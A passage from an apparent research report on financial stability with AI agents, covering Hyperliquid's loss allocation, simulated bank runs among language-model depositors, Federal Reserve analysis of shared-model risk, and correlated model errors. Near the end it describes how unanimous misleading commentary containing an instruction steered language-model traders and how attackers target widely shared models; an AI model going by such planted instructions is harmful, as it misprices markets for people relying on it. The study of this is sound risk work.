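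They tested the rules on the first wave of auto-deleveraging on 10 October. Hyperliquid's actual closures removed about a third as much risk as the best possible allocation would have, and a version of levelling would have removed 90% as much. But their averages imply that even the best allocation would have reduced expected future shortfalls by only about 2%. Computing the best allocation took 32 hours, compared with less than four seconds for levelling.

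Levelling also concentrates the burden. It would have placed 40% of that wave's closures on one user, compared with 11% in reality. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) describes a family of compromises between levelling and equal percentages. An exchange must trade off lower risk against equal treatment, but in the paper's replay of the crash in 18 markets, levelling and a range of these compromises beat Hyperliquid's allocation on both.

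Pseudonymous users can also rearrange their accounts. Suppose P and R are the same person and that person moves both positions into one account. Under levelling, they then lose about 31 tokens instead of 67, and Q loses 69 instead of 33. Schlegel and Mamageishvili prove that, among rules meeting a few basic requirements, only equal percentages remove any gain from both splitting and merging accounts. Levelling at least gives no advantage to splitting, which is the easier of the two when wallets are free. Campbell and colleagues say that splitting can help under the type of ranking used in Hyperliquid's queue, while Chitra finds that the exchange's formula prevents any such gain unless accounts tie.

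With equal percentages, cautious traders pay for the shortfalls of reckless ones. Chitra shows that the cautious ones may leave, which makes the remaining group riskier and drives out more cautious traders.

Chitra also proves that as an exchange grows, no fixed rule can keep shortfalls rare and small, protect the largest winner's profit, and preserve the exchange's future revenue all at once. The proof defines protection as keeping the largest remaining profit in proportion to the total loss that winners share. That total grows with the number of traders, and the largest single profit usually grows more slowly, so a big exchange can fail the test even if it treats everyone equally.

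It also applies only if shortfalls exceed what the exchange can save from its fees. Chitra argues that Hyperliquid met this condition, because the $100.1 million shortfall was hundreds of times larger than the fees it could have set aside during the crash. But an exchange can build a reserve over years. Fortune (2026) put Hyperliquid's annualised revenue at more than $616 million. Setting aside 2–5% of that, the share Chitra considers sustainable, would produce $100 million in roughly three to eight years. Another crash could come before then, but it is still unclear whether a larger reserve could meet all three goals.

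### Where people stepped in

In the October crash, Hyperliquid allocated its losses within minutes, without having to ask anyone for more money. Nasdaq Clearing, by contrast, needed a day to auction Aas's position and most of a week to refill its fund. The London Metal Exchange had no comparable automatic step when nickel prices soared in March 2022. It suspended trading and cancelled completed trades, which Campbell and colleagues say led to legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence.

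In the JELLY attack, the rules also ran as written, but the validators would not accept the result. The vault had the same function in both events. In October it took over positions in many markets at once, with collateral attached, and profited when prices recovered. In March it held one large position in a token that few people traded, and the attacker had chosen that position to make the vault lose money.

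People stepped in again in July 2026, after an abnormal price move in a contract on the shares of the chipmaker SK Hynix caused $59 million of liquidations within minutes. The contract's operator, Trade.xyz, runs markets on Hyperliquid's system without the vault's protection, and its *Liquidation Mechanics* warns traders to expect auto-deleveraging instead. After the liquidations, Trade.xyz promised to cover the losses due to the abnormal part of the move, according to Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*.

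In both cases, people overrode or reversed the outcome because they doubted the price that triggered it. In October the price fall was real, and the automatic allocation stood despite complaints. Software can divide a loss quickly once everyone accepts the price, but it cannot detect on its own whether someone has manipulated that price.

### A shared fund for pseudonymous agents

A fund that covers defaults by AI agents would be open to a similar attack, because one operator could control both the agent that fails to pay and the agent that claims the loss. The fund would have to establish that the two are independent, and it could not do this from wallet addresses alone. Limits on each wallet are easy to evade, so the fund could instead cap the total it pays for any one type of service. The money could then run out before honest sellers claim it.

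The fund's rules could also state in advance who may suspend payouts, on what evidence, and who compensates those harmed by a wrong decision. Hyperliquid had to improvise much of this in March 2025.

Auto-deleveraging would be hard to copy in an agent marketplace. It works because every losing position in perpetual futures has a winning one on the other side, and the exchange can take the winner's profit while returning the collateral. When the consultancy in the first section fails to pay $60 for a dataset, nobody has gained $60 that the marketplace could take. The marketplace could pay all sellers a little less than they are owed, but sellers have their own costs to cover. The data firm owes $40 of its $60 for computing time, so a cut of more than a third would leave it unable to pay the cloud company from that sale.

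## Simulated bank runs and debt rollovers among language-model agents

Hyperliquid's rules determine who bears a loss after it occurs, but they do not prevent the losses that people cause by rushing to protect themselves, as depositors do in a bank run. To find out whether AI agents would do the same, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated deposits and loans. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) presents FRAIL, a framework of three games in which everyone can do well if enough agents keep their money in.

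### How cautious depositors break a sound bank

In the bank-run game, fifteen depositors together hold 15 units of money in one bank. In each of twelve rounds, a depositor either stays or withdraws everything. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal. It also fails if, at the end of a round, its cash and the maturity value of its assets total less than it has promised the remaining depositors.

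If everyone stays, the bank will have 18.17 and owe 16.71, leaving a surplus of 1.46 as a buffer. The first withdrawals do no harm, because the bank pays them in cash. After that, it has to sell 1.18 units of assets for each unit withdrawn. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at maturity, but the bank no longer owes the departing depositor 1.114, so each unit withdrawn shrinks the surplus by about 0.22.

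| Units withdrawn | Value of cash and assets at maturity | Promised to remaining depositors | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.17 | 16.71 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 13.22 | 12.25 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 7.90 | 7.80 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 6.57 | 6.68 | −0.11 |

The bank becomes insolvent once more than 8.48 units have left. It then sells its remaining assets at 0.85 and divides the proceeds, which gives those who stayed about 0.82 per unit if nine units have gone. A depositor with one last chance to withdraw should therefore leave if it thinks the bank is more than about 40% likely to fail. Each depositor who leaves makes failure more likely for the rest, and together they can exhaust a buffer that would have been large enough if they had stayed.

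### Debt rollover and crowdfunding

The second game has one borrower, eight creditors and seven rounds. Each creditor has lent 1 unit. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend it by one round. The borrower has 0.2 in cash and 9.5 in assets. None of the assets mature before round 4, and selling them early brings in only 0.7 per unit.

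This borrower has a much thinner buffer than the bank. If both creditors in round 1 demand repayment, it must sell about 2.63 units of assets to pay them the 2.04 it owes. The remaining assets will be worth 6.87, less than the 6.89 it will owe the other six creditors by round 7. Any two repayments before round 4 make it insolvent.

In the crowdfunding game, fifteen investors have 1 unit each, and a project needs pledges totaling 14 units within nine rounds. If it launches, each investor who pledged receives 1.15 units; otherwise, they get their pledges back. Uncommitted money earns 3% a round while pledged money earns nothing, so each investor would prefer the others to pledge first.

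Fu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3. They ran five episodes for each combination of model, game and condition, 420 in all. In each episode, one model played every role. Agents reported how likely they were to withdraw, demand repayment or pledge, and the software drew their actions from those probabilities.

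In the baseline condition, agents saw the accounts from the previous round but could not communicate or make agreements. The bank failed in 27 of 35 episodes (77%) and the borrower in 29 of 35 (83%). All but three of the borrower's failures came before its first assets matured. Crowdfunding failed in only 23% of episodes, probably because an investor who hesitates does no damage and can still pledge later.

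### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues then gave agents three voluntary ways to commit their money. The software blocked any withdrawal that would break a commitment.

With *paid promises*, the bank, borrower or project founder offers individual agents a bonus for staying. An agent that accepts cannot leave before the agreed term ends. It receives the bonus only if the venture succeeds, but the bonus counts as a debt as soon as the agent accepts.

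With *agreements*, the bank, borrower or founder asks for commitments without paying for them. Those who sign can leave after one round's notice and can see how much money the agreement covers. The party that asked may also show this total to outsiders.

Participants organise *coalitions* themselves. Members see one another's positions and the total they have locked in, and can vote to announce that total. In the bank-run game, members take three rounds to leave and cannot rejoin. Fu and colleagues based this design partly on the clearinghouses through which American banks cooperated in panics before 1914 and partly on modern debt-restructuring procedures.

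The table gives the failure rate for each game, with welfare in brackets. Welfare is the combined payoff of all players, scaled from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

| Commitment | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% (0.22) | 83% (0.17) | 23% (0.79) |
| Paid promises | 46% (0.51) | 49% (0.51) | 3% (0.82) |
| Agreements | 29% (0.62) | 37% (0.63) | 14% (0.88) |
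| Coalitions | 26% (0.74) | 43% (0.56) | 14% (0.92) |

All three helped in every game. Coalitions did best in bank runs, where they saved 26 banks and agreements saved 25. Agreements did best in rollovers, where they saved 22 borrowers and coalitions saved 20. These differences are small. The borrower may benefit from being able to approach the creditors whose loans fall due first, though Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

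Paid promises never produced the highest welfare. They led to the most crowdfunding launches, 34 out of 35, but the average launch came in round 3.3, compared with round 1.3 for coalitions, so money sat idle longer. In bank runs, the bonuses weaken the bank they are meant to protect. A bonus of 0.1 for each of the fifteen depositors would cost 1.5, more than the bank's surplus, and would make it insolvent immediately. Banks used bonuses sparingly, and the average amount committed was only 8.9 units, compared with 10.2 under agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

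Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. The experiment cannot fully separate their effects, because the conditions also differ in who proposes the commitment, how easily agents can leave and what they can see. Payment also worked well in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by letting the others down but all would be better off cooperating. Recent models consistently failed to cooperate when they played once without help. The two remedies that worked best were contracts under which players pay one another depending on what they do, and a mediator that acts for players who delegate their decisions to it. The contract payments only moved money between players, whereas in FRAIL the payments came from the party whose solvency was in question. A bonus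 from a financially sound outsider might therefore work better than one from the bank.

### Why early commitment mattered

The bank could fail only after 8.48 units had left, so it could not become insolvent while 6.52 units were locked in. In every round, agents decided on commitments before withdrawals, so coalitions could lock in units before any left. They locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round. The bank processed at most 3.75 units of withdrawals a round, so even a full run needed three rounds to break it.

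Across the three games, 82% of episodes succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the money at some point in the first three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. The second group includes all the baseline episodes, in which nobody could commit, but the pattern holds without them: among bank runs with some form of commitment, the success rate rose from 58% in the group with the least early commitment to 91% in the group with the most. Part of this may reflect differences between the models, since a model that tends to stay will probably also commit readily.

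Commitments could have helped by holding money in place or by reassuring the agents that had not committed. There is some evidence of reassurance. Without any mechanism, the average reported probability of withdrawing in a given round rose towards 53%. With coalitions, it stayed near 20% among depositors outside the coalition. One Claude depositor that had not signed an agreement cited the 5.604 units already committed and the absence of withdrawals as reasons to stay.

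But a depositor that reported a 20% chance of withdrawing in each of the twelve rounds would have a 93% chance of leaving before the end. The average may combine calm and nervous agents, but at that level of confidence the bank would still have needed the locks.

### Large differences between models

Results varied enormously from one model to another. The table shows how many of five banks survived.

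| Model | No mechanism | Paid promises | Agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All nine bank failures under coalitions involved the two GPT models. Coalitions saved every bank with the other five models, so the average failure rate of 26% does not describe any of the seven models well.

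A model that avoids collapse in one game may not avoid it in another. When DeepSeek played the depositors, no bank failed, but when it played the creditors, they bankrupted the borrower in every episode without a coalition, even when they could sign agreements or accept payment. With coalitions, the borrower survived four times out of five. Fu and colleagues ran DeepSeek at a low reasoning effort because at a higher setting its reasoning often did not finish within the length limit. The absence of bank failures may therefore depend partly on that setting.

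Five episodes are too few to measure any one model's reliability. Even when a model loses all five banks, the 95% confidence interval for its banks' survival rate extends to 43%. The evidence for an overall improvement is much stronger, since coalitions raised the number of surviving banks from 8 to 26 out of 35.

### Are the failure rates realistic?

Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank, borrower or project succeeds if agents cooperate but can easily fail if they don't. The 77% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would cause real banks to fail.

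Runs also occurred when Fu and colleagues repeated the games with four of the models under easier and harder conditions. In the easier version, the bank had more cash and better assets, and by the same arithmetic it could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units of deposits and stay solvent. Without commitments, it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. In the harder version, it could lose only about 3.7 units, and all 20 banks failed without commitments. With commitments, coalitions saved 15, paid promises 10 and agreements 6. This is stronger evidence for coalitions in bank runs than the main experiment, where a single episode separated them from agreements.

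Groups of people have avoided runs in a situation that looks comparable to that of FRAIL's bank, which needs only about 43% of deposits to stay. In *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) had groups of ten students in Canada and China play a bank-run game. They varied the share of depositors who had to stay in order for staying to earn more than withdrawing. When this share was 50% or less, every group ended with all or nearly all depositors staying. When it was 80% or more, every group ended in a run or close to one, and at 70% the results varied.

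The agents seem quicker to withdraw than people in that comparison, but the games differ in important ways. The students could double their money if everyone stayed, while FRAIL's depositors could gain only 11.4%. The students also started each round with new deposits, whereas a withdrawal in FRAIL is permanent, so even a small chance of withdrawing in each round adds up. If every depositor reported a 7% chance of withdrawing in each round, about 58% would leave within twelve rounds, slightly more than the bank can survive. The depositors could not allow for this, because Fu and colleagues did not tell them how many rounds there would be. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that people, too, were more likely to withdraw when they had several opportunities than when they had one.

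The wording of the depositors' prompt may also have mattered. It included a reminder that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds "may indicate elevated risk", which is reasonable advice but could encourage agents to withdraw because others had.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Investors run by language models never withdrew when the fund's finances were strong. In the middle range, where the fund's survival depended on what the other investors did, identical models with identical instructions made different choices. These results are compatible with FRAIL's, because FRAIL's bank is always in this middle range, even in the easier version. Giving each investor its own imprecise information about the fund made their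 decisions more alike. The committed totals in FRAIL may have helped for a related reason, by giving agents some basis for predicting what others would do.

Each episode used a single model, so all its agents shared the same tendency to stay or leave. A mixed group could behave quite differently. Seven depositors who always stayed would be enough to protect the bank, and DeepSeek's depositors came close to always staying when all the depositors ran on DeepSeek. Fu and colleagues did not test whether they would stay while agents running on other models withdrew.

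### When a run spreads to another bank

FRAIL has only one bank, so it cannot show a run at one bank causing a run at another. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) modelled three banks: Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, and a safer regional bank. Each had 50 depositors controlled by GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. The depositors saw the bank's accounts, the previous round's withdrawals and posts by other depositors.

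In the full simulation that Rajan and Ruaño report in detail, depositors withdrew 30% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank, 40% at First Republic and 6% at the regional bank. The first two banks failed, as they did in reality. The simulation's design partly determined this result, because they scripted much of Silicon Valley Bank's decline and counted it as failed once it had lost 25% of its deposits, compared with 35% for First Republic and 40% for the regional bank.

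Rajan and Ruaño's more informative result comes from switching the links between banks on and off, with 20 simulations for each combination. First Republic failed in 20% of simulations when the only link was depositors who connected the two banks. It failed in 5% with only a social network within each bank, and in 5% with only news of the other bank's distress. It failed in 65% with both connecting depositors and social networks, and in 85% with all three. As they increased how strongly bad news carried over from Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic reached a tipping point where it went from usually surviving to usually failing.

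Rajan and Ruaño got the same pattern when they replaced the language model with a simple formula for deciding when to withdraw, so the structure of the network explains most of the contagion in their simulation. FRAIL found that the choice of model can matter just as much. Under identical rules, every bank survived with one model and every bank failed with four others. Rajan and Ruaño could not have seen this difference because they used only one language model. The two studies are not fully independent, because FRAIL's bank has nearly the same proportions of cash, assets and deposits as Rajan and Ruaño's figures for Silicon Valley Bank, and the same returns and sale price.

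Posts spread alarm in one study, while announcements of committed money seem to have calmed depositors in the other, FRAIL. A likely reason is that posts didn't commit anyone to anything, whereas FRAIL's software certified each announced total and held the money in place.

### Commitment without insurance

Members of FRAIL's coalitions keep their money in the bank but do not cover one another's losses. If the bank still fails, they share whatever is left after depositors who withdrew in time have been paid in full. *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (Gorton, 1985) describes how historical clearinghouses went further in a panic, joining banks into something like a single firm that provided deposit insurance. FRAIL's results are therefore evidence for mutual commitment, but only indirectly for a shared fund like the one Nasdaq Clearing used.

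The value of commitment also depends on whether the bank is sound. FRAIL's bank would always survive if everyone stayed, even in the harder version, so Fu and colleagues did not test what happens when agents lock their money into a bank that is already insolvent. In that case, cautious depositors would be right to leave, and a coalition would hold its members in place while outsiders withdrew the remaining cash. To commit safely, agents would first need reliable financial accounts from the bank, which FRAIL supplied every round.

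Commitments might also stop a rumour from starting a run on the data firm described in the first section. Its suppliers could agree to keep delivering on the usual terms for a week, and its customers could agree not to cancel their orders. Software can hold a customer's deposit in escrow, but making a cloud company keep supplying computing time on credit would require a contract with its operator and a penalty for breaking it.

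Timing would be even harder, because agents in an open market could cancel their orders within seconds of hearing the rumour, whereas FRAIL gave its agents a chance to commit before every round of withdrawals. The data firm would need commitments from its suppliers and customers before the rumour started, or the marketplace would have to delay cancellations long enough for them to commit.

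## Many agents on one model: two Federal Reserve economists on the limits of buffers

In the simulated bank runs, every depositor in an episode used the same language model, and the choice of model often determined whether the bank survived. Operators in a real market could be in a similar position if most of them buy their models from the same few companies. A faulty update or hidden weakness in one model would then affect many of their agents at once.

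In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors argue that ordinary financial protection fails against such a shock. Their monograph, dated 22 August, is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. They chose its numbers to illustrate the mathematics, and none comes from data on real agents.

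### Expected harm and the case against capital

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability grows with the number of actions an agent takes before a person checks its work. Severity is the size of the harm minus what the operator can catch and repair in time. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the agent can affect.

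Suppose an agent makes 50 payments between checks, and each payment has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful payment is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If the harm is $100 per account and the operator recovers 40% of it on average, the severity is $60. If the agent can reach ten accounts, the expected harm is 0.049 × $60 × 10, or about $29.

Multiplying averages in this way gives too low a figure if the three factors rise together. An attacker can make harmful actions more likely, delay their discovery and expose more accounts at the same time. In a simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee assumed that attacks affect 3% of sessions. Multiplying the average factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775.

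Banks hold capital against losses that turn out worse than expected. The monograph gives three reasons why nothing can fully play this role for agents. First, the harms have no common unit. One session might expose customer records, misdirect money and break a regulation, and there is no agreed way to convert these harms into one another. Second, safeguards are not interchangeable. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but spare hours of human review cannot make a payment reversible. Third, no reserve can undo some harms, such as the leak of a secret database.

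For harm of this last kind, Nagaraj and Lee prove that review and recovery may be unable to bring the risk within an operator's limit at any cost. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, here the worst 1%. In their example, an irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and has a probability of about 0.6% per session. Sessions with this event therefore make up about 60% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that 1% is at least about $30,000, compared with the operator's limit of $2,500. If neither review nor recovery affects the event, the operator has to make the action impossible, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to perform it.

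### Debts can be made good

These reasons are much weaker when one agent owes another money. The debts are all in dollars, so cash from any source can pay them. If the consultancy in the first section fails to pay the data firm its $60, $60 from a buffer or a fund leaves the data firm no worse off, provided the money arrives before its own $40 bill is due.

Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can reverse as irreversible harm, and the $50,000 event in their example is such a transfer. But a $50,000 reserve would restore the operator's finances even if the recipient never returned the money, so the example doesn't support their conclusion that reserves are useless against such harm. Leaked records or a destroyed database would support it better. Agents can also take on obligations whose breach money can't undo, such as a promise to keep a client's data confidential. A contract can set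 damages for breaking that promise, but they would compensate the client without making the data confidential again.

The impossibility proof also assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption has to be justified for each system, and that the result weakens if review stops some of the actions. In their example, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000, because many of the transfers were well above $50,000. Review would have to stop about 98% of them to reduce that average to $2,500.

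That is demanding but possible. In an earlier simulation in the same monograph, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible transfers. Even so, about 660 harmful irreversible transfers a year would get through if the agents handled a million sessions. The disagreement is also partly about labels. The monograph counts separate authorisation for large transfers as prevention, so a wallet that requires a person's approval for any payment above $1,000 already follows its advice.

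### What a shared model does to a shared fund

The monograph's argument about pooling is stronger, because it applies to money as much as to leaked data. Suppose 100 operators each face a 1% chance of losing $40 in a year. Each pays $1.60 into a fund, which then holds $160, enough to cover four losses. On average, one operator has a loss each year, and if the losses are independent, the fund covers them all in about 99.7% of years. When it runs short, the average shortfall is about $47.

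Now suppose all 100 agents run on one model, and the only danger is a 1% chance that this model fails. Each operator's risk is unchanged, but together the operators lose either nothing or $4,000, of which the fund covers 4%.

The operators would get little warning from experience. The fund would still be sufficient in 99% of years, and because nobody would lose anything in those years, it would look safer than a fund that regularly pays claims. But the average uncovered loss would rise from about 16 cents a year to $38.40. To fully cover a failure of all the agents at once, each operator would have to pay $40 into the fund. It could just as well keep that $40 in its own buffer, which would work whether one agent failed or all did, as long as the shock did not also destroy the buffer's value.

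Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. In their model, each agent's harm has an independent part and a part that comes from a shock common to the whole fleet. As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out, but the common part does not. The average harm per agent in the worst cases therefore approaches a floor:

floor = *M* × *p* / *s* + *μ*

Here *M* is the harm the shock does to each agent, *p* is its probability, *s* is the share of worst cases considered (which must be at least *p*), and *μ* is the average independent harm. In their illustration, the shock does 1 unit of harm with a probability of 3%, and the independent harm averages 0.15. Average harm is then 0.18. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would have fallen towards 0.15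 as the number of agents grew.

The same mathematics applies to bank lending, where a recession hits many borrowers at once. How much it matters for agents depends on how much of their risk is shared, and Nagaraj and Lee don't have data on this. They point out that the most important number is the hardest to estimate, because a fleet-wide failure may have happened once or never.

Agents that share a model can still benefit from pooling. In another of their simulations, a single agent needed $2,245 of protection against a loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Pooling 256 agents reduced this to $153 per agent if they were independent and $782 if they shared a model. The shared-model figure is five times the independent one, but still about two thirds less than the cost for a single agent. The monograph therefore overstates its own result when it describes such a fleet as earning essentially no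 credit for diversification.

Deliberate attacks make matters worse because a model that serves more agents is a more rewarding target. Nagaraj and Lee show that if attackers respond to how much they stand to gain, the floor rises with the number of agents on the model, until successful attacks account for all of the worst cases considered.

### How alike are copies of one model?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on shared errors. The researchers had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 1 would mean that they were always wrong on the same questions.

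By a standard formula, *n* agents with a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. At that correlation, adding agents can never raise the number above 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43. In markets of 5 to 40 agents, the measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the markets were no more accurate than a single agent.

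Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers raters prefer. They compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Preference optimisation may therefore make copies of a model more alike.

The experiment shows that running more copies of a model adds little independent judgement, but the figure of 0.70 is not an estimate for agents that handle money. The models are old, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably increases shared errors. Agents that pay bills also see different invoices and work under different mandates.

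This dependence can be hard to see when the agents appear varied. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all of them share a language model, apparent diversification can become "a single hidden bet". The portfolio methods are fixed calculations, so the danger comes from the model's judgements about their results. The paper recommends using several models and combining them with software that does not depend on any of them.

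Agents can also cause trouble by making the same sensible decision at the same time. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a Bundesbank warning about agents that manage companies' cash. Payments could come to a standstill if similar agents all delay them to preserve cash, and companies could suddenly need far more cash if the agents all speed payments up.

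### A simulated market of language-model traders

Similar behaviour can also stabilise a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each round, the language-model traders saw the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the true value, and could buy, sell or hold.

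Each market combined one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) with "noise traders", which placed random orders. The price rose when buying exceeded selling and fell when selling exceeded buying. Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value. They ran each combination five times.

Tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. In markets without noise traders, it was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Agreement among the traders helped here because the signal they agreed on was roughly correct.

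Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the traders to use a lower estimate. They ran each version three times.

Language-model traders still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did when the comments were generic. But under the misleading comments, the pricing error grew as these traders' share of the market increased. When they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone, and 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards its true value, compared with 100% under the generic comments.

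Volatility in the simulation also rose with the share of language-model traders under both kinds of commentary. Some of that increase is harmless, because a price has to move sharply to follow a value that jumps. Under misleading commentary, volatility rose faster for Haiku and Gemini but only slightly faster for Sonnet.

These results show how badly a shared false message can affect similar agents, but not how often that would happen. The message was unanimous, was repeated every round and included an instruction, and no other source contradicted it. The comparison with noise traders also doesn't show whether human traders would have done better, because noise traders read nothing and so could not be misled. Among agents that buy services, a comparable danger would be a credit-rating service wrongly telling all of the data firm's suppliers at once that the firm is insolvent.

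### How much different models help

Using several models limits the damage any one of them can do. Suppose the 100 operators split evenly among several models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The table shows the effect on their fund.

| Models in use | Loss if one model fails | Chance that $160 is too little | Fund that suffices at least 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 1% | $4,000 |
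| 2 | $2,000 | 2% | $2,000 |
| 10 | $400 | 9.6% | $400 |
| 100 | $40 | 0.3% | $160 |

The original fund runs short much more often with ten models than with one, because more models can fail. But each failure is small enough to insure against. An operator would need to pay in $4 instead of $40.

However, real models' errors are correlated. Begin and colleagues compared four families of small open models and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent forecasters. That is better than 1.4 but far from the assumption in the table.

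Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. What remained was more similar between pairs of capable models than between pairs of weaker ones. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance. They conclude that adding providers does not address the main cause of shared failures.

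The two findings are compatible because Begin and colleagues compared different models with copies of one model, while Ross and colleagues compared different models from one company with models from different companies. An operator that replaces a second copy of a model with a different model probably gains something, but may gain little more by choosing one from another company. The evidence for this is thin, because the 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues analysed all come from the same seven models. The pairs are therefore not independent observations, and the statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the link with capability.

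Different models can also receive the same false information. In a mathematical appendix, Ross and colleagues distinguish similarity caused by a model's design from similarity caused by shared circumstances. Mixing models reduces only the first kind. None of their simulated markets contained more than one language model, so they did not test how much mixing models would have helped against the misleading commentary.

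### When agents defer to one another

Nagaraj and Lee describe a case in which diversity does not help. Every agent runs on a different model, and no shock hits them all, but each agent partly imitates the others. Let *λ* be the share of its peers' average behaviour that an agent adds to its own. If the agents would cause an average harm of *μ* without imitation, the average harm *A* in a large fleet satisfies *A* = *μ* + *λA*, so *A* = *μ* / (1 − *λ*).

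As long as *λ* is constant, imitation makes the average harm larger but not less predictable. The danger arises if agents defer to one another more under stress, because *λ* then rises for all of them together. In the monograph's illustration, *μ* is 0.15, and *λ* is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 under stress. It is 0.292 over the worst 5% of cases and 0.173 overall.

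Adding agents or models doesn't close that gap of about 0.12, because neither a shared model nor a small number of agents causes it. Separating the agents into groups that interact only among themselves can narrow it, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. The gap is still 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64, assuming that stress strikes each group independently, whereas a market-wide panic would affect every group at once.

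Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether agents defer more under stress. They cite experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Ordinary agents may therefore be less inclined to imitate than people are. But agents instructed to maximise profit began to follow others when doing so was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change this tendency. The simulated bank runs do not show whether stress makes agents defer more, because the depositors had a sound financial reason to leave when others left.

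To test whether agents defer more under stress, Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the experiments with short deadlines, conflicting information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If they do, operators could design agents to give their own evidence at least as much weight in a crisis as in normal times.

### Limits on dependence and on permissions

The monograph identifies two further remedies for irreversible harm: exposing fewer agents to the same shock and removing their ability to do the harm. In its basic model, the extra risk from a common shock is proportional to the share of agents exposed multiplied by the share of the danger that remains after prevention, so halving either share halves the extra risk.

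Releasing a model update in stages can reduce the number of agents exposed to a new fault. If ten of the 100 operators receive the update first and a fault appears within a day, the loss is $400 instead of $4,000. Staging does not protect against an unnoticed weakness that is already in every copy.

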